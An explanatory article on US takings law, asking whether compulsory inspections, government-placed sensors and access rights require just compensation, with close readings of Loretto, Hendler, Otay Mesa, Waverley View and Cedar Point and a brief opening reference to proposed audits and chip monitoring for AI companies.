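# Are mandatory inspections and monitoring devices a taking of property?

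## What does the Takings Clause say, and where do inspections and monitoring devices fit?

The Takings Clause, the final clause of the Fifth Amendment to the United States Constitution, reads, "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." A government therefore has to pay the owner when it acquires private property or burdens it so heavily that the Constitution treats the burden like an acquisition. Lawyers call either act a taking.

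Compulsory inspections and monitoring devices are harder to classify under the Takings Clause than the seizure of a house or a field. An inspector who walks through a factory does not acquire it, and a sensor covers only a few inches of wall. But the owner loses some control over who and what may be on the premises, and courts treat that control as a property right in itself. Whether the government must pay for taking it depends heavily on the form of the demand and less on how much the demand costs the owner.

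The question now arises for AI because legislatures have begun to write audits of AI companies into law, and researchers have proposed monitoring hardware for data centres and the chips inside them. No court is known to have decided whether such measures are takings, so any answer has to start from cases about other kinds of property, such as farms, rooftops and raisins.

### The words of the clause

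"Private property" covers much more than land. *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court* (Meltz, 2015), a chronology prepared for Congress, describes the clause as covering every kind of property, real and personal, tangible and intangible. Machines and trade secrets can qualify, and in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Supreme Court applied the clause to raisins. Lawyers also think of ownership as a bundle of separate rights, so a government can take one and leave the owner the rest. The usual example is an easement, a right to cross or use somebody else's land.

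The property right that matters for inspections is the right to exclude, meaning the owner's right to keep others off or out of the property. The U.S. Supreme Court majority called it a fundamental element of property in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), a case about union organisers' access to farms. The majority accepted that state law generally creates the rights that the clause protects, but said a state cannot avoid paying compensation just because the right it takes does not exactly match one recognised in its own property law.

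The Supreme Court has broadened the meaning of "taken" over time. At first it applied the clause only to condemnation, in which the government files suit to acquire property by eminent domain, its power to do so without the owner's consent. The government concedes the taking in such a suit, and the parties usually argue about the price. From the 1870s the Court also let owners sue when the government had invaded their property without a formal proceeding, for instance by building a dam that flooded it. This is called inverse condemnation because the owner sues. In 1922, the Court held in *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* that a regulation which "goes too far" can be a taking even if nobody enters the property.

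Disputes over inspections and devices will nearly always be inverse condemnation claims. A legislature that orders an inspection does not normally think it is taking property, so the owner has to persuade a court that it is.

The "public use" requirement is rarely an obstacle for the government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023) describes many cases in which the Supreme Court deferred to legislatures on what counts as a public use. The outer limit may be *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), where five justices allowed a city to acquire private land and transfer it to another private party under an economic redevelopment plan. Many states then passed laws to restrict the practice. Checking a factory for dangerous emissions is a far more conventional public purpose than the one in *Kelo*, so an inspection law seems unlikely to fail on this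 ground.

"Just compensation" usually means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. But in *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that after a fairly conducted tax sale, the starting point is the auction price, even for a home assessed at $194,400 that sold for $76,008.

The compensation owed for a taking can be zero. Washington State used the interest on small or short-lived deposits of clients' money to fund legal services for the poor. In *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), the Supreme Court assumed that this was a taking but found no violation, because the clients could not have earned any interest net of administrative costs and so were owed nothing. Likewise, an owner who objects to a small sensor could prove a taking and collect very little.

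*Brown* also illustrates that the clause requires the government to pay for taking property but does not forbid the taking. The Supreme Court inferred this in *Kohl v. United States* (1875), reasoning that a rule against taking property without compensation implies a power to take it with compensation. A finding that an inspection programme takes property therefore need not end the programme. The government would have to compensate the owners, however, and the total could be substantial if the programme covers thousands of sites.

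The usual justification for making the public pay is fairness between citizens. The Supreme Court wrote in 1960 that the government should not force a few people to carry burdens that the public as a whole ought to bear (quoted in Reason's *Innocent Property Owners Deserve 'Just Compensation' When Cops Wreck Their Homes*, 2026). A good public purpose therefore does not by itself excuse the government from paying. But this principle does not settle individual cases, since every regulation burdens some people more than others.

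The clause originally bound only the federal government. According to FindLaw's *The Fifth Amendment's "Takings" Clause*, the Supreme Court applied it to the states in 1897 through the Fourteenth Amendment. A state legislature that orders inspections is therefore bound by it, as Congress is.

### Physical takings and use restrictions

Courts sort alleged takings into two main groups and judge them by different methods. The first group is physical takings, where the government acquires, occupies or enters property, or authorises somebody else to do so. The Heritage Foundation's *The Takings Clause* gives the example of a house that the government condemns to widen a road. Courts apply a per se rule to physical takings, which means that the kind of action is enough to establish a taking. The government must pay for what it takes, regardless of how useful the road is or how little the owner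 will miss the land.

A use restriction, by contrast, limits what owners may do with their property without letting anyone else occupy or enter it. For example, a town's zoning rules might forbid a homeowner to open a car repair shop in the garage. The homeowner may lose money, possibly a lot, but keeps the whole garage and can still keep others out. For such rules, courts generally apply the *Penn Central* test, named after a 1978 case, weighing the economic impact of the rule, its interference with the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government action. But if a regulation leaves land with no economically beneficial use, courts treat it as a taking without weighing these factors.

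Whether a rule counts as a physical taking or a restriction on use can decide a case, even when the economic effect is the same. In the raisin case, a federal programme required raisin handlers to set aside part of the crop for the government in order to support prices. The Supreme Court held that this was a physical taking. It also accepted that a limit on how many raisins could be sold might have cost the growers just as much without being a per se taking. The difference is that the set-aside gave the government the raisins themselves. This distinction is formal, as critics may point out, but the Court reasoned that means matter under the Constitution as well as ends.

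A government also cannot avoid the per se rule by choosing a different legal instrument, such as a regulation. Lawyers often call a use restriction that goes too far a "regulatory taking", but the U.S. Supreme Court warned in *Cedar Point* that this label can be misleading. A regulation that gives somebody else property, or a right to enter it, is still a physical taking, as the set-aside rule for raisins was.

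Inspection laws are hard to classify as use restrictions or acquisitions because a lawyer can describe the same law in two ways. The lawyer can say that the law regulates the owner's right to exclude by making an exception for inspectors, which sounds like a use restriction, or that it transfers part of that right to the government, which sounds like an acquisition. In *Cedar Point*, which concerned limited access by union organisers, the six justices in the majority chose the second description and the three dissenters preferred the first.

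### Four demands on one factory

Suppose a company makes industrial solvents in a plant closed to the public, and the state wants to know whether vapour inside stays below a legal limit. The state could find out in at least four ways, each of which would burden the company differently. The details below are invented.

The mildest intrusion is a single visit, in which an inspector takes readings for two hours and leaves. The company loses some staff time and a little privacy but keeps all its rights over the plant. Under *Cedar Point*, an isolated entry like this, with no continuing right to return, is at most a trespass. A trespass is a civil wrong for which an owner may be able to claim damages, but courts do not treat it as the acquisition of a property right. If the inspector had lawful authority to enter, the visit may not be a trespass at all.

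Now suppose the state gives its inspectors an access right, a legal entitlement to enter the plant on any working day. Even if nobody comes for a year, the company has lost its power to refuse entry, and if the entitlement runs with the site, any later owner will be bound too. This looks much more like an acquisition, and after *Cedar Point* an access right is a per se taking unless an exception applies. The exceptions are broad, however. The majority expected that they would generally cover ordinary health and safety inspections, either because property law never gave owners a right to refuse a lawful search or because the owner accepted inspection as a reasonable condition of a permit.

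A third possibility is a government-owned device. The state bolts a shoebox-sized sensor to a wall beside the vats, and only state technicians may open or move it. Nobody needs to visit daily, and the company loses almost no money. But the sensor is there day and night, and the company can't remove it or use the part of the wall it occupies. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court found a taking in much the same situation, where state law required a landlord to accept cable-television equipment on her roof.

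Finally, the state could order the company to buy an approved sensor, install it, keep it running and send in the readings. This owner-bought device might cost $50,000, easily the most expensive of the four demands for the company. Yet no stranger enters the plant and no government property sits in it. The company owns the sensor, can probably choose where to put it, and can sell it if the plant closes. The order resembles a requirement to fit sprinklers or guard rails, and is most naturally judged as a use restriction.

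The company's takings claim can therefore be stronger when the requirement costs it less. The shoebox costs it almost nothing but gives it a claim to per se treatment, whereas the $50,000 sensor probably leaves it with a balancing test. A legislature that wants to avoid takings claims thus has some reason to make owners buy the equipment themselves, even though the clause is meant to protect owners from public burdens.

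Actual rules often combine these demands. A company might have to buy a sensor, which the state then seals and sends somebody to check every quarter for tampering with the seal. The required purchase and the quarterly visits raise separate questions, and a court could answer them differently. If the sensor's readings reveal how the company makes its solvents, disclosing them could also destroy the value of a trade secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court treated the disclosure of certain trade secrets as a taking where a statute had guaranteed their confidentiality.

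### A reasonable search and a compensated one

Inspections also fall under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses against unreasonable searches and seizures. It covers administrative searches, which check compliance with regulations rather than look for evidence of a crime. In a Fourth Amendment case over the solvent plant, a court would decide whether the inspection was lawful by asking whether the inspectors had proper authority, whether they needed a warrant and whether they kept to a reasonable scope. In a takings case, the court would decide whether the government owes the company compensation for the inspection.

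An owner can challenge the same rule as both a seizure and a taking. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's summary of *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, the growers challenged the access regulation as an illegal seizure under the Fourth Amendment and an uncompensated taking under the Fifth. They lost on both claims in the court of appeals, and the Supreme Court decided only the taking claim, in their favour.

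Whether the government acted lawfully and whether it owes compensation can be separate questions. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Court Of Appeals Carves Out Necessity Exception* describes the case of Carlos Pena, whose Los Angeles shop suffered about $60,000 of damage when police fired tear gas into it during a thirteen-hour standoff with an armed fugitive. Pena did not dispute that the officers had acted lawfully and reasonably, but he argued that the city should pay because it had deliberately destroyed his property for a public purpose. According to Reason, his lawyers argued that the Takings Clause presupposes that the government has a good reason for what it does. This is a strong argument on the text, because "for public use" describes legitimate government action and nothing in the clause limits compensation to cases of misconduct.

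Pena lost in November 2025. The Ninth Circuit held that there is no taking when officers destroy property while acting reasonably in the necessary defence of public safety. The judges worried that, on Pena's theory, the government would commit a taking whenever an ambulance scraped a parked car. Their holding makes reasonableness, the central idea of Fourth Amendment law, part of takings law too. The majority in *Cedar Point* had already tied takings to reasonableness for searches, but on a different ground. It reasoned that owners traditionally had no right to shut out an official making a reasonable search, so a search that complies with the Fourth Amendment and state law takes nothing from them.

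Courts disagree about how far this reasoning extends. In *Baker v. City of McKinney*, Justice Sotomayor (2024) wrote that the courts of appeals were divided over whether the government must pay when it damages property under its police power, the general power to protect public safety and welfare. The Supreme Court has not yet resolved the split. Buehler (2026), in *Justices Decline To Consider Police Raid Takings Circuit Split*, reported on October 19 that the Court had declined to hear two more cases on the question.

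## When is equipment that the government puts on private property a taking?

The leading case is *Loretto* (1982), a dispute over cable-television equipment on a landlord's roof. The Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation is always a taking. Such an occupation is the lasting presence of a person or object on private property, by government authority and against the owner's will. Lower courts have since applied this rule to monitoring wells and underground sensors, and those decisions are the closest precedents for a law that puts measuring equipment on private premises.

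### The cable on the roof

Jean Loretto bought a five-storey apartment building on West 105th Street in New York City in 1971. The previous owner had let a cable company, Teleprompter, run a line across the roof for a flat fee of $50. The cable was slightly less than half an inch thick and about 36 feet long, with two metal boxes, each a four-inch cube. It was part of a chain of cables that ran from roof to roof around the block, and at first it served only other buildings. Teleprompter dropped a line to a building when a tenant there wanted television. Loretto noticed the equipment only when the company connected one of her tenants, two years after she bought the building.

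Until 1973, the cable company Teleprompter usually paid landlords 5 per cent of the revenue it earned from their buildings. New York then passed section 828 of its Executive Law, which barred landlords from interfering with the installation of cable equipment or charging the company more than a state commission considered reasonable. The commission set the normal fee at a one-time payment of $1. Landlords could still require someone else to pay for installation and the company to cover any damage.

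Loretto sued in 1976 on behalf of building owners across the state and lost in the New York courts. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reasoned that the law served a legitimate purpose, cost her little and did not upset the expectations on which she had based her investment. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision 6–3.

Justice Marshall, writing for the majority, did not dispute the law's purpose, but he treated whether the state had to pay as a separate question. He wrote that when the government authorises a permanent physical occupation, there is a taking "to the extent of the occupation", even if the public benefit is large and the owner's loss is small. This applied even though a private company owned the cable.

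The size of the equipment did not affect whether it was a taking either. The dissenting justices put its volume at about an eighth of a cubic foot. The majority replied that this left out two larger silver boxes, which by Loretto's account brought the total to about one and a half cubic feet, but added that whether there was a taking did not depend on whether the equipment was "bigger than a breadbox". A court should consider the amount of space when deciding how much compensation to award.

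### Why the Court chose a strict rule

Marshall relied partly on precedent. The Supreme Court had found a taking in 1872 when a dam permanently flooded someone's land, and state courts had found takings by telephone lines, rails and underground pipes that took up very little room. By contrast, the Court had found no taking in 1879 when a city's temporary dam blocked access to a property without touching it.

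He also argued that an occupation harms an owner more thoroughly than other regulation does. Most rules remove one ownership right and leave the rest. An owner whose space is permanently occupied by somebody else cannot possess it, keep the occupier out or use it for anything. The owner may still have a legal right to sell the space, but that right is worth little because the buyer could not use the space either. Property law has long protected owners' expectation that they will be left in possession, and Marshall thought that forcing them to give a stranger complete control of part of the property "literally adds insult to injury".

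Marshall's remaining reasons were practical. Most people would agree that a state takes property if it makes landlords accept other people's swimming pools on their roofs. If a pool is a taking and a cable is not, courts would have to decide how large an object must be to count as a taking, and he saw no principled way to do so. The presence of a fixed object is also easy to prove, since the parties will rarely disagree about it. This is probably the rule's most useful feature in a case about a small monitoring device, because a court can find a taking before it hears any evidence about money.

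Teleprompter argued that Loretto could get rid of the cable by no longer renting out apartments, since the law applied only to rental buildings. Marshall rejected this argument because it would also let the government claim some of a landlord's apartments as permanent offices, on the theory that the landlord could always leave the rental business. Many regulators might try a similar argument, but a state that wanted to place a sensor in a factory would gain little by arguing that the company could close the factory.

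The majority called its holding "very narrow". It left the amount of compensation for the state courts to decide, and it did not affect laws that require landlords to install their own equipment, such as smoke detectors.

### Justice Blackmun's dissent

Justice Blackmun, joined by Justices Brennan and White, would have applied the balancing test that the New York court had used. He thought the majority had turned a constitutional question into a quibble over whether the cable "permanently occupied" the roof or "temporarily invaded" it. He also pointed out that the cable was not permanent in the ordinary sense, because the law required Loretto to accept it only while she rented out the building and the company wanted it there.

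Blackmun could not see why the cable was a taking when the mailboxes that New York already required landlords to provide in apartment buildings were not. The mailboxes took up more than five times as much space, and landlords had to pay for them, while Loretto paid nothing for the cable under section 828. She had also admitted that she had no other use for the space, and the cable may have made the building more attractive to tenants.

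The majority's main reply was that the cable belonged to Teleprompter, so Loretto could not control where it went or move it when she wanted to repair the roof. This difference is real, since workers had damaged her building when they drilled and stapled the cable into place, and she might have prevented this if she had owned the cable. But it shows only that her burden was different from that of a landlord who must buy a mailbox, not that it was greater.

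Blackmun also predicted that owners would shape their claims to fit the rule. At oral argument, Loretto's lawyer had already suggested that there would be a taking even if Loretto owned the cable, because the company's signal would still pass through it. On that theory, a stranger could "occupy" property without leaving any object on it. The majority did not adopt the suggestion and said that a law requiring landlords to own the cable might raise a different question.

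His last worry was that the case would take up a great deal of court time over very little money. The majority's approach carries that risk, but under it an owner with a small loss does not have to persuade a court that the loss is large enough to matter.

### How long is permanent?

Blackmun's doubts about the word "permanent" became important when federal agencies put monitoring equipment on private land. The fullest discussion is in *Hendler v. United States* (1991), a decision of the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the trial court in Washington where owners bring most large compensation claims against the federal government.

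Henry Hendler and his co-owners owned land in Riverside County, California, near a hazardous waste site called the Stringfellow Acid Pits. Contaminated groundwater was moving from the pits towards a source of drinking and farm water. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked to drill wells on the owners' land to track and extract the contamination, but they refused. In September 1983, the EPA ordered them to allow access under Superfund, the federal clean-up law, with significant civil penalties if they interfered. The EPA's contractors drilled five wells, and the State of California drilled at least thirteen more.

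The trial judge declined to find a physical taking without knowing more about how long the government meant to stay. The Federal Circuit thought the existing facts were enough. The wells were about 100 feet deep, lined with plastic and stainless steel and capped with reinforced cement. They had been there for years, and the EPA had set no date for removing them. They were at least as permanent as Loretto's cable, which was held in place by a few screws and bolts.

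According to the appeals court, "permanent" here "does not mean forever, or anything like it". The government can take property for a fixed period, just as a tenant can lease it for one. During the Second World War, the government took over the rest of a company's warehouse lease, and the Supreme Court treated this as a taking even though the lease would end. The judges contrasted the wells with a government driver who parks on vacant land to eat lunch and then leaves, which would be a trespass at most. They declined to say where the line falls between those two examples.

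The Federal Circuit later considered much smaller devices in *Otay Mesa Property, L.P. v. United States* (2012). Between 1999 and 2005, the U.S. Border Patrol had placed fourteen underground motion sensors on five parcels of largely undeveloped land beside the Mexican border. The owners also complained about patrols, new roads and a tented structure, but they had sued too late for the court to hear those claims.

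The government did not contest liability for the sensors. It filed a statement accepting that it had taken an easement to install, maintain and replace them, and to cross the land to reach them. Because nobody disputed the point, the decision is weaker authority than *Hendler* on whether such devices are takings. Even so, *Otay Mesa Property, L.P. v. US* (Federal Circuit, 2015) described the court's earlier ruling as holding the United States liable.

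In 2012 the parties disputed whether the easement was temporary. The Border Patrol would remove a sensor when it no longer needed it, and would remove or relocate one on thirty days' notice if the owners obtained a permit to develop the land. The trial court reasoned that an easement either side could end was temporary, and awarded about $3 million on that basis. The Federal Circuit disagreed and sent the award back for recalculation. It reasoned that the Border Patrol had not indicated that it meant the easement to be temporary, that the easement had not ended, and that it could continue indefinitely if the owners left the land undeveloped. The court compared the owners with Loretto, who could have had the cable removed by giving up her rental business.

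These decisions do not fit perfectly with *Loretto*. Marshall wrote that temporary invasions call for a more complex balancing of factors, which suggests that duration helps decide whether there is a taking. In *Otay Mesa*, the Federal Circuit said that the duration of a physical taking affects only the compensation. Marshall's examples of temporary invasions make the two views easier to reconcile. They were people handing out leaflets in a shopping centre, boats crossing a private marina and floods that came and went. None of them shut the owner out of a particular space, as a sensor would if an agency bolted it to a wall for six months. The Supreme Court has since moved towards the Federal Circuit's view, because the majority in *Cedar Point* also treated duration as relevant to the amount owed. A removal date may therefore not protect an agency from a claim, although it may well reduce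 what the agency has to pay.

### Access orders, servicing visits and other installers

*Hendler* also raised the question of whether the EPA's order was itself a taking, even before anyone had drilled a well. The order allowed officials to build wells, lay pipes and electric lines, install storage tanks, and do anything else they needed to investigate the contamination.

The trial court ruled that issuing the order was not a taking. According to *Hendler v. United States*, a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter, the court reasoned that the order deprived the owners of their right to exclude others but did not physically dispossess them or prevent every economically viable use of the land. The Federal Circuit sharply criticized this reasoning, writing that the government has no right to make itself a joint occupant of someone's land and that the right to exclude applies "especially"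 to the government.

The Federal Circuit nevertheless left the ruling on the order in place. The trial court had treated the order as a possible regulatory taking, and the owners had offered no evidence on the factors that kind of claim requires, such as economic impact. They did not need that evidence for the wells, which were a physical occupation. The Federal Circuit also left open whether the order and the later events together might amount to a regulatory taking. A similar order may be easier to challenge today, because *Cedar Point* treats many access rights as per se takings.

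Once the wells were in place, government vehicles came onto the land from time to time to service them and collect information. The court held that these intermittent visits were part of the taking. The government acted as if it owned an easement, and it took the owners' right to exclude for as long as the wells were there and needed servicing. A taking can therefore extend beyond the few inches a device occupies if somebody must regularly inspect or repair it. The easement in *Otay Mesa* likewise included a right to cross the land to reach each sensor.

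The federal government also denied responsibility for the wells that California had drilled. The trial judge agreed because he did not think the state was acting as a federal agent in the usual legal sense. The Federal Circuit reversed him on this point as well, because California's officials had entered under the EPA's order, with substantial federal funding and under a formal cooperation agreement. It did not matter that the state might have had the power to drill on its own. An agency that orders an owner to admit a contractor's equipment would probably be responsible for that equipment too.

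The owners won on liability, but according to ELR's *Hendler v. United States* (1999), the Federal Circuit later held that the government owed them no compensation.

### What happens when permission runs out

Hendler and his co-owners refused access, but many owners in their position negotiate. *Waverley View Investors, LLC v. The United States* (U.S. Court of Federal Claims, 2018) concerned land next to Fort Detrick, an Army base in Maryland. The Army had dumped chemicals, medical waste and other material in unlined pits on the base. By 1997, it was concerned that contaminated groundwater had moved under the neighbouring property, Waverley View. It later drilled wells on its own side, less than twenty feet from the boundary, and found contamination about a thousand times the limit for drinking water.

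The government then sought access to Waverley View to drill monitoring wells. If the owner resisted, it would have to pay for a legal fight with federal authorities and would risk civil penalties and some of the clean-up costs. The owner instead negotiated an agreement, which the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Waverley View Investors, LLC v. USA* dates to 24 April 2013. The Army installed its wells and a gravel access road. According to ELR's *Waverley View Investors, LLC v. United States* (2018), the agreement expired in November 2014. The authorities withdrew but left the wells and the road. By the time of the decision, the Army and the EPA had told the court that they needed no further testing there.

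The owner argued that the agreement had preserved its right to claim compensation. The government replied that the owner had consented and that any complaint was a matter of contract law. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims agreed with the government about consent for the period of the agreement. It held that the owner had consented voluntarily, that a clause reserving the owner's rights did not undo the consent, and that the Army had not gone beyond the agreed work. After the agreement expired, however, the wells and the road stood on the land without permission. The court, following *Hendler*, held that this was a permanent taking of the ground they covered and valued that ground at $1.06 per square foot.

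The owner's consent can still be called voluntary even though the owner gave it to avoid penalties. The usual justification comes from contract law, where a threat to use a legal power in good faith does not normally count as duress. The EPA had a statutory power to seek access. Had the owner refused, the government would have had to compel access or do without it, and if it had compelled access, the owner could have claimed compensation for the wells from the start, as Hendler did. So the owner had a genuine alternative, although an expensive one, and chose an agreement with an end date.

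This justification weakens as the penalties grow. If refusing would cost a company more than its site is worth, no sensible company will refuse, and its "agreement" is hard to distinguish from an order. *Waverley View* does not settle how much pressure is too much. It is also a trial court's decision, which other judges need not follow. The Federal Circuit's decision on the owner's appeal, *Waverley View Investors, LLC v. US* (2019), is nonprecedential.

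An access agreement should cover what happens to the equipment when the agreement ends. The government lost part of the case over wells and a road it was no longer using. It could probably have avoided this by removing them before the agreement expired or by negotiating permission to leave them.

### One company's equipment on another's premises

The Supreme Court had already considered the role of consent in *FCC v. Florida Power Corp.* (1987). Cable companies had leased space on an electricity company's poles, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reduced the rent. The electricity company argued that this was a taking under *Loretto*. The Court disagreed because an occupation is a taking when the owner is required to accept it, and this company had chosen to lease the space when the law at the time did not require it to. The Court expressly left open whether it would be a taking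 if the FCC forced a company to accept attachments or to keep them.

The Court applied the same idea to land in *Yee v. City of Escondido* (1992), a dispute over rent control for mobile-home parks. It wrote, in a passage quoted in *Ladd v. US*, that a physical taking occurs only where the government "requires the landowner to submit to the physical occupation of his land".

In 1996, Congress created the situation that *Florida Power* had left open by giving cable and telecommunications companies a right of access to utilities' poles. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Gulf Power Co. v. United States* (1999) that this compulsory access was a taking under *Loretto*. The utilities still failed to overturn the law, because the court found that it gave them a way to obtain just compensation. The same cable could therefore be on a pole under an ordinary lease before 1996 and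 as the result of a taking afterwards, because the utility had lost the power to refuse it.

In *Bell Atlantic v. FCC* (1994), the FCC had ordered local telephone companies to reserve space in their exchanges, the buildings where telephone lines meet, so that competitors could install equipment there. The federal appeals court in Washington set aside this requirement because the FCC's general powers did not clearly authorize it, without ruling that it was an unconstitutional taking. The court required clear permission from Congress because the order would raise a takings problem wherever it applied, and compensation claims could commit public money that Congress had never approved. Congress gave that permission in 1996.

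*Bell Atlantic* gives owners a way to resist monitoring equipment before it is installed. A court might read an agency's broad power to "regulate" or "inspect" narrowly if the agency uses it to put devices on private premises. A legislature can avoid this problem by expressly authorising the devices and providing for compensation in case a court finds a taking.

### A working test

Courts have not turned these decisions into a single test. The most useful facts for predicting how a court would treat a monitoring device are who placed it, whether the owner can have it removed, and how long it will stay.

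A device is most likely to be a taking if the government installed it, or authorised someone else to do so, against the owner's wishes. In the solvent plant described earlier, it would make little difference whether the sensor on the wall belonged to the state, a contractor or a university that the state had appointed. If the company voluntarily hired an auditor and let the auditor install a sensor, the case would look more like *Florida Power* and there would probably be no physical taking. The outcome is harder to predict if the law requires every solvent plant to accept an auditor's sensor but lets the company choose the auditor and negotiate the terms. *Florida Power* suggests that being forced to accept a sensor matters more than being able to choose the auditor.

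An owner's ability to remove the device means a legal right to do so without an unacceptable burden, not just the physical ability. Loretto could have ended the occupation of her roof, and the landowners in *Otay Mesa* could have had the sensors moved, but only by changing how they used their property, so the courts still found permanent takings. There might be no taking if the company could tell the state to collect its sensor at any time, for any reason and without a penalty, because the sensor would then be there by permission. If the company withdrew its permission and the state left the sensor in place, *Waverley View* suggests that a taking would begin then.

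Duration is the least certain of the three. The owner's case is easiest when a sensor has no removal date. A sensor that stays for several months is probably a taking too, though the government would owe less compensation. An inspector who carries a meter through the plant and takes it away does not occupy any part of the plant. An air sampler that the state leaves running over a weekend falls between these cases. It excludes the company from a small space for two days, much less than the years in *Hendler*, and a court could reasonably call it either a brief trespass or a very small taking.

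## When is a right to enter and inspect a taking?

What the owner has lost is less obvious with a right to enter than with a bolted-down sensor, because nothing stays on the property between visits. Before 2021, many lower courts treated temporary access as a taking only if the owner could win under the *Penn Central* balancing test. Since *Cedar Point* (2021), an access right has been a per se taking even if the visits are short or occasional, unless an exception applies. The Supreme Court's reasoning covers inspectors as well as the union organisers in that case.

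### Three hours a day, 120 days a year

California's Agricultural Labor Relations Act of 1975 protects farm workers' right to organise. Under the Act, a state board adopted a regulation that gave unions a "right to take access" to farms for up to four 30-day periods a year. To use it, a union had to file a notice with the board and send the employer a copy. Its organisers could then enter for an hour before work, an hour at lunch and an hour after work. Two could come for each work crew, plus one more for every 15 workers above 30. They could not disrupt the farm's operations, and an employer who interfered with their access risked sanctions for an unfair labour practice.

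Two growers challenged the regulation. Cedar Point Nursery grew strawberries in northern California with about 100 full-time workers and more than 400 seasonal ones, none of whom lived on the property. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of its complaint, organisers from the United Farm Workers arrived without notice at 5 a.m. one day in October 2015 and called through bullhorns in a shed where hundreds of people were preparing plants. Some workers joined the protest and others left. Fowler Packing Company, a Fresno grower of table grapes and citrus, turned organisers away in July 2015.

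The growers asked a court to stop the board from enforcing the regulation, arguing that it took an easement from them without compensation. They did not ask for money. They also did not try to satisfy the *Penn Central* test, so they could win only if the regulation was a per se taking.

The trial judge dismissed the case because the regulation did not open the farms to the public permanently and continuously. A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed. It recognised regulations as per se takings only if they impose a permanent physical invasion or leave the owner with no economically beneficial use of the property. The organisers' access did neither, since it did not let members of the public cross the farms at any hour of any day. Judge Ikuta and seven colleagues dissented when the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case. In her view, the state had transferred an easement, a traditional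 form of property, from the growers to the unions.

The Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit 6–3. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, asked whether the government had physically taken property for itself or somebody else, or had only restricted how the owner could use it. He concluded that the regulation gave unions a right to be on the growers' land and took away the growers' right to keep them out, rather than restricting how the growers used the land. This made it a per se taking, so the growers did not need to show that the visits had caused them any loss.

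### Planes, boats and a shopping centre

Roberts argued that this conclusion followed from older cases. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), military aircraft flew so low over a family's farm that they grazed the treetops and terrified the chickens. The Supreme Court found a taking even though only 4 per cent of the take-offs and 7 per cent of the landings at the nearby airport crossed the farm. It sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether the government had taken a temporary or a permanent easement, because this would affect the compensation. Roberts cited *Causby* to show that intermittent entry can be a taking and that duration affects only the compensation.

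In *Kaiser Aetna v. United States* (1979), a developer had dredged a private pond, turned it into a marina and connected it to a nearby bay and the ocean. The federal government claimed that the pond was now a navigable water, so the developer could no longer keep the public out. The Supreme Court held that the government could not impose this public access without paying for it. The developer would still have owned the marina and could have gone on using it, much as the growers could go on farming.

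The most difficult precedent for the majority was *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980). California's highest court had held that the state constitution protected people who handed out leaflets in a privately owned shopping centre. The owner claimed that this took its right to exclude, but the Supreme Court applied the *Penn Central* factors and found no taking. California's labour board argued that limited access to a farm should be judged the same way.

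Roberts replied that the shopping centre was open to the public, with about 25,000 visitors a day, while the farms were not. He distinguished rules about how a business treats people on premises it has opened to everyone from a right to enter premises it has closed. He also cited a 1964 decision in which the Court rejected a motel's claim that a ban on racial discrimination took its property.

This distinction probably matters for inspections too. An inspector who looks around a supermarket's aisles during opening hours is much like the people with leaflets in *PruneYard*. The supermarket's storeroom and the solvent plant described earlier are more like the farms, since neither is open to the public.

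### Justice Breyer's dissent and the majority's replies

Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, accepted that the government must pay when it appropriates property or permanently occupies it, but he thought California had done neither. The regulation let organisers visit the places where workers gathered, at set times. In his view, this limited the growers' right to exclude people from their farms but did not transfer that right to the unions, the state or anyone else. He added that this kind of access did not match any traditional interest in land. It was not even a true easement, because it did not burden a particular parcel.

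Roberts answered by citing a dictionary definition of appropriation, "taking as one's own", and the regulation's phrase "take access". This does not settle much, since the same loss can be described either way. His better argument was that California law let the growers keep organisers out before the regulation but not afterwards. He did not require an exact match with state easement law, because courts find a taking even when the government occupies land without going to court or gaining formal title.

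Breyer's main argument was that the Court's earlier cases had reserved the per se rule for permanent access. In *Loretto*, the cable case, the majority wrote that "[n]ot every physical invasion is a taking" and said that temporary limits on the right to exclude called for balancing. Unlike an owner whose space is permanently occupied, the growers kept the use of all their land, and organisers could be on it only about 4 per cent of the time. *Loretto* also gave an example of access that was not a per se taking, under a federal labour law that let union organisers into non-working areas for as long as they were organising. Breyer called that law almost identical to California's regulation.

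He illustrated the distinction with his own woods. If a law lets you enter them whenever you wish, you have a permanent right to use them, even if you rarely go. If it lets you enter only on certain occasions, you have no permanent right, and a court should ask whether the law goes too far.

Roberts thought it made no sense to treat a right of entry on 365 days a year as a taking and to judge a right on 364 days by a completely different test. The labour board had conceded that a public path across someone's land might be a per se taking even if people could use it only in daylight. Roberts also pointed out that the leading case on the federal labour law, *NLRB v. Babcock & Wilcox Co.* (1956), had not involved a takings claim. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, argued in a separate opinion that *Babcock* supported the growers, because it had let organisers onto company property only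 where the employees lived there and the union had no other reasonable way to reach them.

The example of 364 days is hard for Breyer to answer. He allowed that a right of access for that long might be a taking, either because it would be an easement or because it would go too far, but this makes the line between permanent and temporary access less clear than he suggested. But the majority also had to draw a line, between an access right and an isolated trespass, and that too is a matter of degree when no law expressly grants the right.

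The justices also disagreed about the older cases. Breyer pointed out that the flights in *Causby* had ruined the farm's commercial chicken business, and that the Court had required the damage to be "substantial". In *Kaiser Aetna*, the Court had written that more than one factor contributed to its conclusion. Roberts replied that *Kaiser Aetna* may have referred to *Penn Central* but had ended with a categorical statement that the government must pay for physical invasions. He also quoted a later description of *Causby* as requiring the government to pay for the airspace it uses "no matter how small" the share. Breyer's account of the reasoning in these cases seems more natural, although their results are consistent with the majority's rule.

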